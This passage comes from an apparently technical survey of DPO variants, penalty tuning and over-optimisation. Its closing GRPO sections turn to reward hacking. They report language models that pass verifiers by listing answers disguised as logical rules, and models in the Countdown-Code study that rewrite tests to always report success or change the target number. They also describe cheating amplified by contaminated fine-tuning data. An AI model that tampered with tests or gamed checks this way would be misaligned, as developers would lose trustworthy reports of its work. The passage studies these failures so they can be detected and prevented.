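If Δ overshoots the target, the gradient changes sign and moves Δ back towards it. When the first answer wins a share p of the recorded comparisons, the two possible labels push Δ in opposite directions, and the average loss is lowest at Δ = (2p − 1)/(2β). The average DPO loss is instead lowest at Δ = log(p/(1 − p))/β. The table compares these two values of Δ at β = 0.1.

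| Share of comparisons won | Best Δ under DPO | Best Δ under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 11 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

The same β permits much less movement under IPO, so a developer who switches losses has to choose β again. The early evidence for IPO was limited. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the original paper showed that DPO overfitted and IPO did not on a synthetic bandit problem, a choice among a few fixed options. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) credits IPO's boundedness with resolving over-optimisation, but language models trained with IPO can still over-optimise, though less than those trained with DPO.

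IPO's fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than the target, a model with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly. At β = 0.1, a preferred answer that starts out e⁸ times less likely than the rejected one ends up e³ (about 20) times less likely.

Like DPO, IPO does not constrain absolute probabilities, because its loss depends only on Δ. The outcomes (0.4, 0.1) and (0.04, 0.01) therefore have equal IPO losses. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with both IPO and DPO.

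### Losses that restrain absolute probabilities

A loss can distinguish those two outcomes only if it includes a term that depends on more than Δ. The simplest such term is −λ log π_θ(y_w|x), the usual supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss on the preferred answers, weighted by λ. Shi and colleagues list Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron among the models whose training included such a term. The SFT term always rewards making the preferred answer more likely, even when that answer is already more likely than under the reference model.

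Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive acts only when the preferred answer has fallen below its reference probability. It replaces Δ in the DPO loss with

$$\Delta-\lambda\max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}\right).$$

When the preferred answer's probability is below its reference level, its log-ratio then has a weight of 1 + λ, compared with 1 for the rejected answer's. In the earlier example with gradients (1, 0) and (2, 1), the preferred answer's probability stops falling when λ reaches 1. But the loss can still decrease while the preferred answer becomes less likely, if the rejected answer's probability falls far enough. With λ = 1, final probabilities of 0.04 and 0.000001 give a lower loss than 0.4 and 0.1, although the preferred answer has lost four fifths of its initial probability.

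Guo and colleagues derive their remedy, proximalised preference optimisation (PRO), by splitting the DPO loss in two. For a pair in which the first answer wins with probability p, and with z = βΔ, the average DPO loss is

$$-\left(p-\tfrac12\right)z\;-\;\tfrac12\log\sigma(z)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-z).$$

The first part of the loss uses the preference labels and pushes the winner's probability up. The rest is lowest at z = 0 and penalises any change in the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. It uses no labels, so it can also be applied to answers that nobody judged. Standard DPO applies it only to recorded pairs, so the probabilities of both answers can fall together without penalty. PRO treats all the unrecorded answers as one additional answer, whose probability is 1 minus the total for the recorded ones, and also penalises changes in the ratio between its probability and those of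 the recorded answers.

For a fully flexible model, PRO's optimum multiplies the combined reference probability of the unrecorded answers by a constant C. It multiplies a recorded answer's reference probability by more than C if the answer wins more than it loses, and by less than C if it loses more than it wins. With one pair per prompt, the preferred answer has the largest multiplier. Since the multipliers average to 1, the preferred answer must become more likely than it was under the reference model.

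Im and colleagues instead penalise changes in the pair's total probability. Their loss, N-DPO, represents each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Write S_θ for the sum of the pair's two means under the model in training, and S_ref for the same sum under the reference model. N-DPO adds the penalty

$$\lambda\,\big(\log S_\theta-\log S_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)^2.$$

Without averaging over tokens, small changes per token would add up to very large changes in the total for long answers. The penalty allows probability to move from the rejected answer to the preferred one, but discourages it from moving between the pair and other answers.

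The next table applies each addition to the outcomes from the start of this section, treating each answer as a single token. For PRO, it shows the unweighted loss from the two comparisons with the remaining answers, at β = 1.

| Addition | At (0.4, 0.1) | At (0.04, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT term | 0.92λ | 3.22λ |
| DPO-Positive (subtracted from Δ) | 0 | 1.61λ |
| PRO | 0.13 | 1.53 |
| N-DPO | 0.05λ | 4.32λ |

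All four favour the first outcome. PRO and N-DPO also discourage the pair from gaining probability, which could slow learning when both recorded answers are better than the model's usual ones.

None of these terms controls which unrecorded answers gain or lose probability. PRO fixes their combined probability at the optimum, but training can still move probability from a harmless answer to a harmful one. When answers are long, the recorded pair has negligible total probability under both the trained and reference models, so the combined ratio for all other answers stays close to 1 even when the pair's probabilities change. PRO's restraint then mainly pulls each recorded answer's implicit reward towards zero.

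### Results and costs

Im and colleagues compared all of these losses except PRO on three models trained on UltraFeedback. The first three columns give length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates in per cent. The last three give the change in average score, in points, on seven benchmarks of knowledge and common sense.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-7B | Mistral change | Llama change | OLMo change |
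|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 | – | – | – |
| DPO | 23.7 | 21.7 | 9.0 | −2.8 | −3.3 | −1.6 |
| DPO with SFT term | 20.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 | +3.9 | +0.5 | −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2 | 15.9 | 4.4 | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 | 25.0 | 9.9 | −1.0 | +3.0 | +0.7 |

DPO-Positive protected benchmark scores on all three models, but it lost nearly all of DPO's gain in win rate, and on Llama it did worse than no training. The SFT term lowered Llama's win rate far more, probably because it pulls the model towards UltraFeedback's preferred answers, which other models wrote, and away from its own better-tuned style. The same kind of term helped in the refusal experiment, where the model had written the answers itself, so the benefit of restoring the preferred answers' likelihood depends on how good those answers are.

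N-DPO had the highest win rate for each model, and its benchmark scores beat DPO's throughout. It also averages log-probabilities over tokens in the DPO part of the loss, but averaging without the penalty gave worse results, so the penalty accounts for some of the improvement. This evidence comes from the paper that proposes the method. When added to SimPO, a related loss that has no reference model, the penalty raised OLMo's win rate from 5.2% to 8.7% but increased the drop in its benchmark scores from 0.7 to 4.8 points. The paper notes that its analysis does not extend to online training.

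Guo and colleagues tested PRO on Mistral-7B with UltraFeedback, taking each method's best results over a range of β. The pairwise version of PRO reached a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 20.2%, compared with 18.4% for DPO. It scored 29.0 on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, where DPO scored 19.2. On ARC's science questions, it scored slightly lower than DPO, 61.3 against 61.8. In another experiment, on Pythia-6.9B, DPO's answers became much longer during training while its win rate fell. With PRO, answer length and win rate stayed nearly constant.

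PRO adds almost no computation, because it reuses probabilities that DPO already calculates. It does add a setting, α, which weights the label-free part of the loss. If α is too low, the loss may have no minimum. Guo and colleagues tested PRO on individually rated answers after discarding 99% of the good ones. At α = 2.5, the model won 5.6% of comparisons and often repeated meaningless tokens. Raising β up to a hundredfold did not fix this, but at α = 17.5 the model won 57.2%.

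Another approach replaces the KL penalty from which DPO derives its loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) looks for other measures of distance from the reference model that keep the loss tractable without driving both answers' probabilities towards zero.

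## Setting DPO's penalty strength and stopping point

Whichever loss a developer picks, the penalty strength β and the number of training steps together determine how far DPO moves the model from its reference model. As the model moves away, its answers usually improve at first and then get worse. The training loss does not show when answers start getting worse, so someone has to find that point by judging them.

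### How β and training time set the distance

In DPO's derivation, β alone determines the optimal policy and therefore its KL(π‖π_ref). In practice, training usually stops before reaching an optimum, and pairs with unanimous labels have no finite optimum, so the KL also depends on the number of training steps.

β also multiplies the gradient, so it affects the size of each step. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) addresses this double role. A single preference pair shows the effect. Under plain gradient descent, and if the gradients of the two answers stay constant, Δ grows at a rate proportional to βσ(−βΔ). The table gives Δ after the same amount of training at five values of β (the learning rate times the number of steps times the squared length of the gradient difference is 100).

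| β | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ | 0.5 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

At β = 10 the loss flattens early, and at β = 0.01 the steps are tiny, so the model moves furthest at a value in between. Optimisers such as Adam divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels most of the effect of β on step size, so the model usually moves further with a smaller β. Either way, estimating KL(π‖π_ref) from answers sampled from the trained model is safer than inferring the distance from β.

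### Win rates at increasing distance

In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues measured how quality changes with this distance. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit TL;DR dataset, in which people compared short summaries of Reddit posts. They trained each size separately with DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose hinge loss max(0, 1 − βΔ) has zero gradient once βΔ reaches 1. Seven values of β for each combination of size and loss gave 63 configurations. Each ran for one epoch (one pass through the data), with four intermediate checkpoints. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

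For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL(π‖π_ref) grew. Most runs with a low β did best after about 25% of the epoch, then got worse while the divergence kept increasing. The model had not seen any pair twice by then, so memorising repeated examples cannot explain the decline.

Smaller models fared worse at the same settings. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference than the larger ones did and began to decline almost at once. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, had found that larger policies over-optimised a reward model about as much as smaller ones. These results are compatible because a DPO model also serves as its own implicit reward model, so a larger network may improve the reward as well as the policy.

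IPO declined less than DPO and generally stayed closer to the reference at the same β. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it showed little or no over-optimisation. SLiC behaved much like DPO, even though its loss, like IPO's, stops rewarding a wider gap at a fixed point. One difference is that IPO also penalises Δ for overshooting the target, which SLiC does not.

None of the easily computed training statistics located the peak. As noted earlier, the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs had little or no correlation with DPO's win rates, and it predicted win rates no better under SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss was no more informative.

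GPT-4's verdicts are also a proxy for the intended objective. If GPT-4 tends to choose responses with a trait that DPO has learned to exaggerate, the measured win rate can keep rising after J has started to fall. In that case, stopping when the win rate peaks means stopping too late.

### A formula for the curve

Gao and colleagues had fitted a formula to the true reward of policies that reinforcement learning trained against a reward model, and Rafailov and colleagues found that it also describes DPO's win rates. With d as the square root of KL(π‖π_ref), the formula is

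$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where a and b are positive constants fitted to the measurements. For small d the term in a makes R rise, and the logarithm eventually reverses it. The slope is a − b − b ln d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). The gain returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is always e times as far out.

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, R peaks at about 1.36 when d ≈ 2.7, a divergence of about 7.4 nats. At d ≈ 7.4, or about 55 nats, the model is no better than at the start. Stopping at half the best d gives 85% of the maximum gain, while stopping at twice the best d gives 61%. If the formula holds and the best d is uncertain by a factor of two either way, it is better to stop early or choose a larger β.

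The formula's fitting error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula, so the data do not establish the logarithmic form. The choice between the formula and the quadratic in d matters mainly beyond the peak. With the same peak, the net gain falls to zero at about 55 nats under the formula and about 30 under the quadratic in d. Both curves also fall without limit, whereas a win rate cannot go below zero.

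Predicting the peak from early measurements is risky too. Gains of 1.00 at d = 1 and 1.31 at d = 2 give the constants above and a peak at 7.4 nats. If the second measurement were 1.40, the predicted peak would move to almost 14 nats. A useful fit therefore needs some runs that go past the peak. The size of the dataset doesn't supply the constants either. Aouad and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect.

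In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, adding a KL penalty affected how far the policy moved from its initial version. At a given distance d, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the true reward. If the same holds for DPO, β and early stopping are largely two ways of choosing d.

### Larger models and the choice of a checkpoint

Rafailov and colleagues tested only small Pythia models, saying they lacked the computing resources for larger ones. More recent evidence comes from *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026). They ran DPO on Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-34B with the UltraFeedback preferences, at β = 0.1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct compared each checkpoint's answers to 805 prompts with those of the model before training. For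 every base model, the win rate rose over the first few epochs and then dropped significantly.

The turn came much later than in the low-β summarisation runs, where it often came within a quarter of an epoch. Barla and colleagues trained small adapters (a few added parameters, with the rest of the model frozen) on different data, so this comparison can't show what caused the delay. It does show that a number of steps that works in one setting is a poor guide to another. The 34-billion-parameter result also makes it unlikely that over-optimisation is confined to very small models, although it is weak evidence about the far larger models of 2026.

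A common way to choose a stopping point is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data. Barla and colleagues found that this checkpoint was worse than the one with the highest win rate, and that answers were often better when held-out loss was higher.

A developer therefore has to sample and judge answers at several checkpoints, ideally for several values of β. The comparison is noisy. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points. Seven values of β with five checkpoints each give 35 candidates. If all were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would look six or seven points better than it was. Reserving a second set of prompts for the chosen checkpoint removes this bias but not the judge's preferences, so people should judge some of those answers.

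Aouad and colleagues' ceiling on true reward, described earlier, gives a rough check on the distance. For the 92,000 pairs in the summarisation dataset, the ceiling stops rising at a divergence of at most about 12 nats. This figure is too rough to use as a target, but a run that goes far beyond it is suspect.

### Longer answers

Length is the best-documented trait that DPO exaggerates. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR and on HH-RLHF. The preferred answers in these datasets are on average only 8% and 5% longer than the rejected ones. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long, well outside the usual range of the data. Lower values of β gave longer answers.

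Checking the implicit reward only against the preference data would have missed the bias, because the reward had little or no correlation with length on the recorded answers. On answers that the trained model wrote itself, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in implicit reward.

Answer length may also affect the DPO loss directly, apart from any bias in the labels. Raising every token's probability by 1% adds about 2 to the log-probability of a 200-token answer but only 0.5 to that of a 50-token answer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents a proof that DPO is sensitive to length and a modified loss that shortened answers by 10% to 40% while improving performance. If the loss contributes to length bias, matching the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers will not fully remove it.

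Park and colleagues' correction subtracts α|y| from the reward in the shared goal, where |y| is the answer's length in tokens. Repeating DPO's derivation with this term gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big).$$

When the preferred answer is longer, the length term already accounts for part of the preference, so the model learns less from the pair. At α = 0.01, for example, a pair whose preferred answer is 50 tokens longer starts with a gradient weight of 0.38 instead of 0.5. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the starting weight is 0.62.

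The correction kept answers much closer in length to the starting model's. Corrected runs with a low β wrote answers about as long as those from standard DPO at β = 0.5, but their win rates were higher by nearly 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR. On HH, standard DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. Further training increased length and divergence but not the win rate. The corrected run improved steadily over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate and less than 40% of the divergence.

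Park and colleagues suspect that the early peak partly reflects GPT-4's bias toward long answers. They cite earlier work in which the win rates of 13-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in their answers. Some of the early gain may therefore have come from longer answers rather than better ones, and GPT-4's verdicts do not distinguish the two.

Correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues applied the same correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter model on TL;DR, its win rate still rose and then fell as it moved further from the reference model, and they suggest that the correction may even have made the decline worse. At small divergences, the corrected model did worse than standard DPO. They also found that the implicit reward depended more on length in weaker models and in runs held closer to the reference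 model. They hypothesise that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features of the data. Length is one such feature, and a model penalised for it can still rely on others.

A later comparison in *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) was less favourable to the correction. On Llama-3-8B, DPO with the correction had a lower length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than standard DPO in all four settings tested, by margins ranging from less than 0.1 to 7.5 points. This is a poor result on the measure that should have suited the correction best, though the strength of the length penalty may need tuning for each dataset.

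### A stronger penalty: χPO

The methods so far choose a good point on the curve or remove one cause of the decline. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, asked whether the decline is inevitable with a fixed dataset or whether DPO makes poor use of the information it has. Their answer turns on coverage, which they measure for a policy π as

$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

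This coefficient equals 1 plus the χ² divergence used earlier to bound a proxy's error. The reference model has a coefficient of 1, and a policy that always gives an answer with reference probability 0.01 has a coefficient of 100. A high coefficient means the data contain little information about the answers the policy favours.

The χPO method changes one function in the DPO loss. DPO takes the logarithm of each probability ratio z = π_θ/π_ref, whereas χPO uses z + log z and clips the resulting difference between the two answers. The added z term amounts to a χ² penalty on top of the KL penalty, and it matters most for answers whose probability has grown a lot. Suppose one answer has a reference probability of one in a million and an estimated reward of 1, while all others have a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone makes this answer about 22,000 times as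 likely, so it appears in 2% of responses. Under the combined penalty, the optimal policy makes it less than nine times as likely. Such a penalty limits a rare good answer as much as an exploit.

The extra term also makes the loss depend on absolute probabilities. In the previous section's example, both answers start at 0.2, and the outcomes (0.4, 0.1) and (0.04, 0.01) have equal DPO losses. At β = 1 and without clipping, the χPO loss is 0.05 for the first outcome and 0.20 for the second, so χPO favours the first, in which the preferred answer became more likely.

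Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability and a suitable β, the trained policy π̂ satisfies

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

for a comparison policy π. Here n is the number of pairs, rewards lie between 0 and R, V limits the differences between implicit rewards, |Π| is the number of policies the model can express, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. A comparison policy with ten times the coverage coefficient needs ten times as much data for the same guarantee. DPO's corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could express, even when a good policy is well covered. Some of DPO's over-optimisation therefore comes from the algorithm and not just from missing data.

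The theorem requires preferences that follow Bradley–Terry, a model that can express the optimal policy, and recorded answers sampled from the reference model. The factor e^{2R} is about 22,000 at R = 5, so a developer can use the result to see how error scales, but not to decide how many pairs to buy. A developer using χPO must also still choose β. The best value depends on the comparison policy's coverage and true reward, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data. A value chosen without knowing these still gives a guarantee, but the bound then contains C^π instead of its square root.

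They also show that adding an SFT term to DPO does not, in general, give the same protection. Earlier proofs for that combination assumed a convex set of policies, meaning that a model that can express two policies can also express any mixture of them. Language models do not meet this condition.

### When the pairs come from another model: POWER-DL

Many developers train on answers that other models wrote, which violates χPO's sampling condition. Rashidinejad and Tian show that when an answer rarely appears in the data, it may win or lose its only comparison by luck. Training can then promote a poor answer that won, or damage a model that already preferred a good answer that lost.

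The proof of both failures uses three possible answers, rewards between 0 and 1 and a restricted softmax policy. In the first case, with a probability of at least 10%, DPO and IPO lose more than 0.15 of expected reward relative to the best available policy for every positive β, and χPO does so whenever β is at most 1/3. The 10% corresponds to the product of two probabilities. A comparison expected once in the dataset appears exactly once with a probability of about 1/e, and at a reward difference of 1 its label is wrong with a probability of 1/(1 + e). The divergence from the reference to the best policy is small, so staying close to the reference does not prevent the failure in this example. In the second case, the model starts at the best policy, and DPO makes it worse by more than 0.1 with the same probability.

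Their remedy has two parts. The first, POWER, drops the reference model and trains against a pessimistic reward. Among rewards that fit the recorded preferences about equally well, it favours one that makes the policy look poor relative to the preferred answers in the data. It also adds an entropy bonus, which encourages the policy to spread its probability, with less weight on longer answers. With ℓ(y) for log π_θ(y|x)/|y|, the average log-probability per token, the practical loss is

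$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\Big[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)+\tfrac{1}{|y_w|}-\tfrac{1}{|y_l|}\Big]\right)-\eta\beta\,\ell(y_w).$$

The last term rewards the preferred answer's likelihood, and η sets its weight.

POWER's guarantee compares the trained policy with any policy that the preference data cover well, whether or not the reference model would have written that policy's answers. The shortfall shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of preference pairs, but grows with the square of a coverage coefficient. The guarantee assumes that the set of candidate rewards includes the true one. In the three-answer examples, POWER avoids the first failure once η exceeds a threshold that falls roughly as 1/N, but it does not avoid the second, where it loses more than 0.2.

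The second part, dynamic labels (the "DL" in POWER-DL), addresses that failure. Each label starts at 1, which represents full trust in the recorded preference, and gradually moves towards the value at which the pair's gradient would be zero. The model learns the preference for a frequently compared pair before the label has moved far, but for a rarely compared pair the label moves first and the model keeps its original preference. Rashidinejad and Tian prove this for a simplified case in which each pair is updated in isolation, so the two proofs cover the parts of POWER-DL separately.

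The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates, in per cent, from their experiments on Llama-3-8B. The "existing" columns show runs that start from the base model after supervised fine-tuning and use answers already in the dataset. The "own" columns show runs that start from the instruction-tuned model and use answers that model generated.

| Training | HelpSteer2, existing | UltraFeedback, existing | HelpSteer2, own | UltraFeedback, own |
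|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 4.8 | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| DPO | 18.5 | 22.5 | 40.9 | 44.2 |
| IPO | 20.1 | 10.6 | 43.0 | 36.6 |
| χPO | 11.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 44.3 |
| POWER | 29.6 | 23.7 | 43.5 | 46.9 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5 | 27.0 | 47.2 | 49.0 |

χPO did much worse than DPO on existing answers and about as well or slightly better on the model's own, as its sampling condition would predict. (The starting models differ as well, so the source of the answers may not be the only reason.) POWER-DL did best in every column. These are single scores after training, though, and do not show whether POWER-DL's quality would fall if the run went on longer.

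### Agreement between several models: PEPO

Barla and colleagues' own method, PEPO, estimates uncertainty from disagreement between models. It splits the preference pairs into L separate parts and trains one DPO-style model on each. After a correction that puts the models on a common scale, it gives each answer the lowest probability any model assigns it, then rescales these minima to add up to 1. If two models give three answers probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), and the correction is the same for both, the minima are (0.2, 0.3, 0.1) and the final probabilities are (0.33, 0.50, 0.17). The first answer has the highest probability in the first model but ends up behind the second answer because the second model gives it only 0.2.

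PEPO's guarantee, like POWER's, depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy, and it doesn't require knowing the distribution that produced the recorded answers. However, the proof treats every prompt and answer as a separate entry in a table, and its error bound grows in proportion to the number of possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers, so the bound is no use for sizing a real preference dataset. Even for one prompt with three answers and a 10% chance of failure, the theorem requires 16 models, whereas the experiments used two to four.

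In a simulation with three answers, χPO's performance depended on whether the reference model matched the source of the data. The recorded answers included the best one 93% of the time. When the reference model had the same distribution, χPO and PEPO both beat DPO. When the reference model gave the best answer a probability of only 0.00025, χPO treated that answer's high estimated reward as unreliable and chose a worse one. PEPO still found the best answer, given enough data.

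On the UltraFeedback runs described earlier, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off if L was large enough, whereas DPO's fell. At each method's best epoch, PEPO beat the untrained Llama model in 76% of comparisons, against 71% for χPO and 70% for DPO with an SFT term. On Mistral, the figures were 87%, 83% and 72%. These win rates are not adjusted for length, and the best epoch was chosen using the same judge that produced the scores. On Zephyr and Mistral, raising L further reduced performance because each model then had less data.

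PEPO also takes more compute to use, since every answer requires several models. Sampling exactly from the combined distribution took about 80 hours for one evaluation, while an approximation that takes the minimum token by token took 1.25 hours. Barla and colleagues used the approximation for their main results. PEPO produces a combination of models rather than a single checkpoint, so it suits only the last stage of training. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any DPO-like method can achieve the same kind of guarantee for general models when the data distribution is unknown.

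## Choosing the reward for GRPO

Unlike offline DPO, GRPO uses its proxy to score the policy's answers throughout training, so a poor answer can receive a low score as soon as the policy generates it. But if the proxy scores an answer too highly, the next update makes that answer more likely. GRPO needs only one number per answer, so it can use many kinds of reward, each with its own errors.

| Reward | What it measures | What it can miss |
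|---|---|---|
| Answer check | Whether the final answer matches a known one | Faulty or missing reasoning |
| Test suite | Whether a program passes certain tests | Untested inputs, tampering with the tests |
| Reward model | Which answers people would probably prefer | Qualities that the preference data represent poorly |
| Step-by-step reward model | Whether each reasoning step looks sound or promising | Whether the steps solve the problem |
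| Model judge | Another language model's opinion of the answer | Anything that the judge overlooks or unduly favours |
| Weighted sum | Several qualities at once | Whether a high total includes the quality that matters most |

### Checks that accept wrong answers

An answer check that only compares the final number with a known solution gives no credit for fluent writing. According to DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the company used rules of this kind for reasoning tasks because neural reward models were prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them would have taken extra resources and complicated the pipeline.

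Rule-based rewards can also be wrong. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes code verifiers that run only the tests visible to the model, or that accept printed output as evidence that the code is correct. A program can pass either check without doing what the task requires.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a less obvious gap between the reward and the intended task. The model receives descriptions of trains and their cars, with each train labelled eastbound or westbound, and must write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier tests the rule on the same trains, so a model can pass by listing the answers (train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on), even though the list is useless for any other train. Some models wrote the list so that it looked like a rule, by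 naming particular cars.

To detect these lists, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars but kept their properties the same. A real rule still gives the right labels, whereas a list fails because it refers to trains that no longer exist. Models from the GPT-5 and Olmo 3 families gave answers that passed the original check and failed the renamed one. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral gave no such answers. Across all models, 458 of these answers came from the harder half of the twenty difficulty levels and 40 from the easier half. GPT-5-mini gave none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

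These model families differ in far more than whether they had reinforcement learning against a verifier, and OpenAI has not said that it trained GPT-5 with GRPO. Helff and colleagues give stronger evidence about the verifier from a controlled experiment, in which they trained two identical base models with Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning pipeline and changed only the check used as the reward. A gap between the original and renamed scores opened midway through training with the original check and kept widening, but stayed near zero with the renamed check. The paper's main text does not name GRPO as the algorithm, so the result is better evidence about verifiers than about GRPO's update. It shows that a simple change to a check can remove the incentive for a shortcut, although someone first has to notice that the shortcut exists.

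### Habits the model already has

GRPO can only reinforce answers that the policy samples, so the harm from a loophole depends partly on how often the starting model uses it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an arithmetic game in which the model must combine a list of numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file that holds the problem and the file that holds the test, so it can pass by solving the problem, changing the target, or rewriting the test to always report success. Researchers at AI companies had reported similar tampering in their own training environments. Those reports make the loophole realistic, but they are evidence about GRPO only where the researchers name it as the algorithm.

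Khalifa and colleagues used GRPO with a reward for passing the test and a basic reward for correct formatting, and measured true correctness separately. All eight instruction-tuned models that they trained directly could edit the test, but six got better at the arithmetic and did not learn to cheat. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. Training with a seriously flawed verifier can therefore still improve the intended result, at least over a run of this length.

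The researchers then repeated the experiment with an extra fine-tuning stage before GRPO. They used about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini and, as is common practice, kept every solution that passed the test. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and the filter could not remove those cases because it relied on the flawed test. About 1.2% of the data, or fewer than 200 solutions, contained cheating.

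After this fine-tuning, the models' cheating rates were still near zero when GRPO began, but during GRPO those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80% and 90%. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of problems when it always chose the most probable token, and on 85% when it sampled at a temperature of 1. Legitimate performance stalled or fell as cheating increased. Yet Llama-3.1-8B, which had the same data and reward, hardly cheated, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

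Khalifa and colleagues also kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 solutions and varied the share that were cheats, using 5%, 10% and 20%. Cheating began earlier with larger shares. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time in all three cases, while Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the smallest share and at roughly half with the larger two. Since the amount of data was fixed, the share of cheats must explain these differences.

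The demonstrations also seem to have influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained on them, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was not, changed the target to a number it could reach. The models also differ in size, so this comparison is weaker than the one with fixed data. These results give developers a reason to screen fine-tuning data with a stricter check than the one that will supply the GRPO reward.

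### When accepted errors outgrow correct answers

A pass-or-fail verifier gives the same reward to a correct answer and to a wrong answer it accepts, so it is not obvious why training should favour either. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (September 2026), Moya, Thornley and Lin derive a condition under which the share of accepted wrong answers grows during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and they model training as continuous ascent along the exact gradient of the acceptance rate.

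Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and q the hacked share. Write s_cor, s_err and s_rej for the gradients of the log-probabilities of giving a correct answer, an accepted error and a rejected answer. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that probability fastest. The hacked share grows exactly when

$$(s_{\mathrm{err}}-s_{\mathrm{cor}})\cdot(s_{\mathrm{cor}}-s_{\mathrm{rej}})\;+\;q\,\|s_{\mathrm{err}}-s_{\mathrm{cor}}\|^2\;>\;0.$$

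Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage and the second hack bias. Leakage is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. Hack bias cannot be negative, and it increases with q because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted answers.

The derivation takes two steps. The hacked share rises when the log-ratio of accepted errors to correct answers rises, and a small step along the acceptance gradient g changes that log-ratio in proportion to (s_err − s_cor)·g. Because the three probabilities always add up to 1, the acceptance gradient can be written as

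$$g = p(1-p)\big[(s_{\mathrm{cor}}-s_{\mathrm{rej}})+q\,(s_{\mathrm{err}}-s_{\mathrm{cor}})\big].$$

Multiplying this by s_err − s_cor gives the two terms.

Suppose a prompt has one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, each with its own adjustable logit (the score that a softmax turns into a probability). The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if q is above one half, meaning that accepted errors already outnumber correct answers. The table shows how such a model changes when the accepted error starts out twice as likely as the correct answer.

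| Correct | Accepted error | Rejected | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 70% | 67% |
| 17% | 58% | 25% | 77% |
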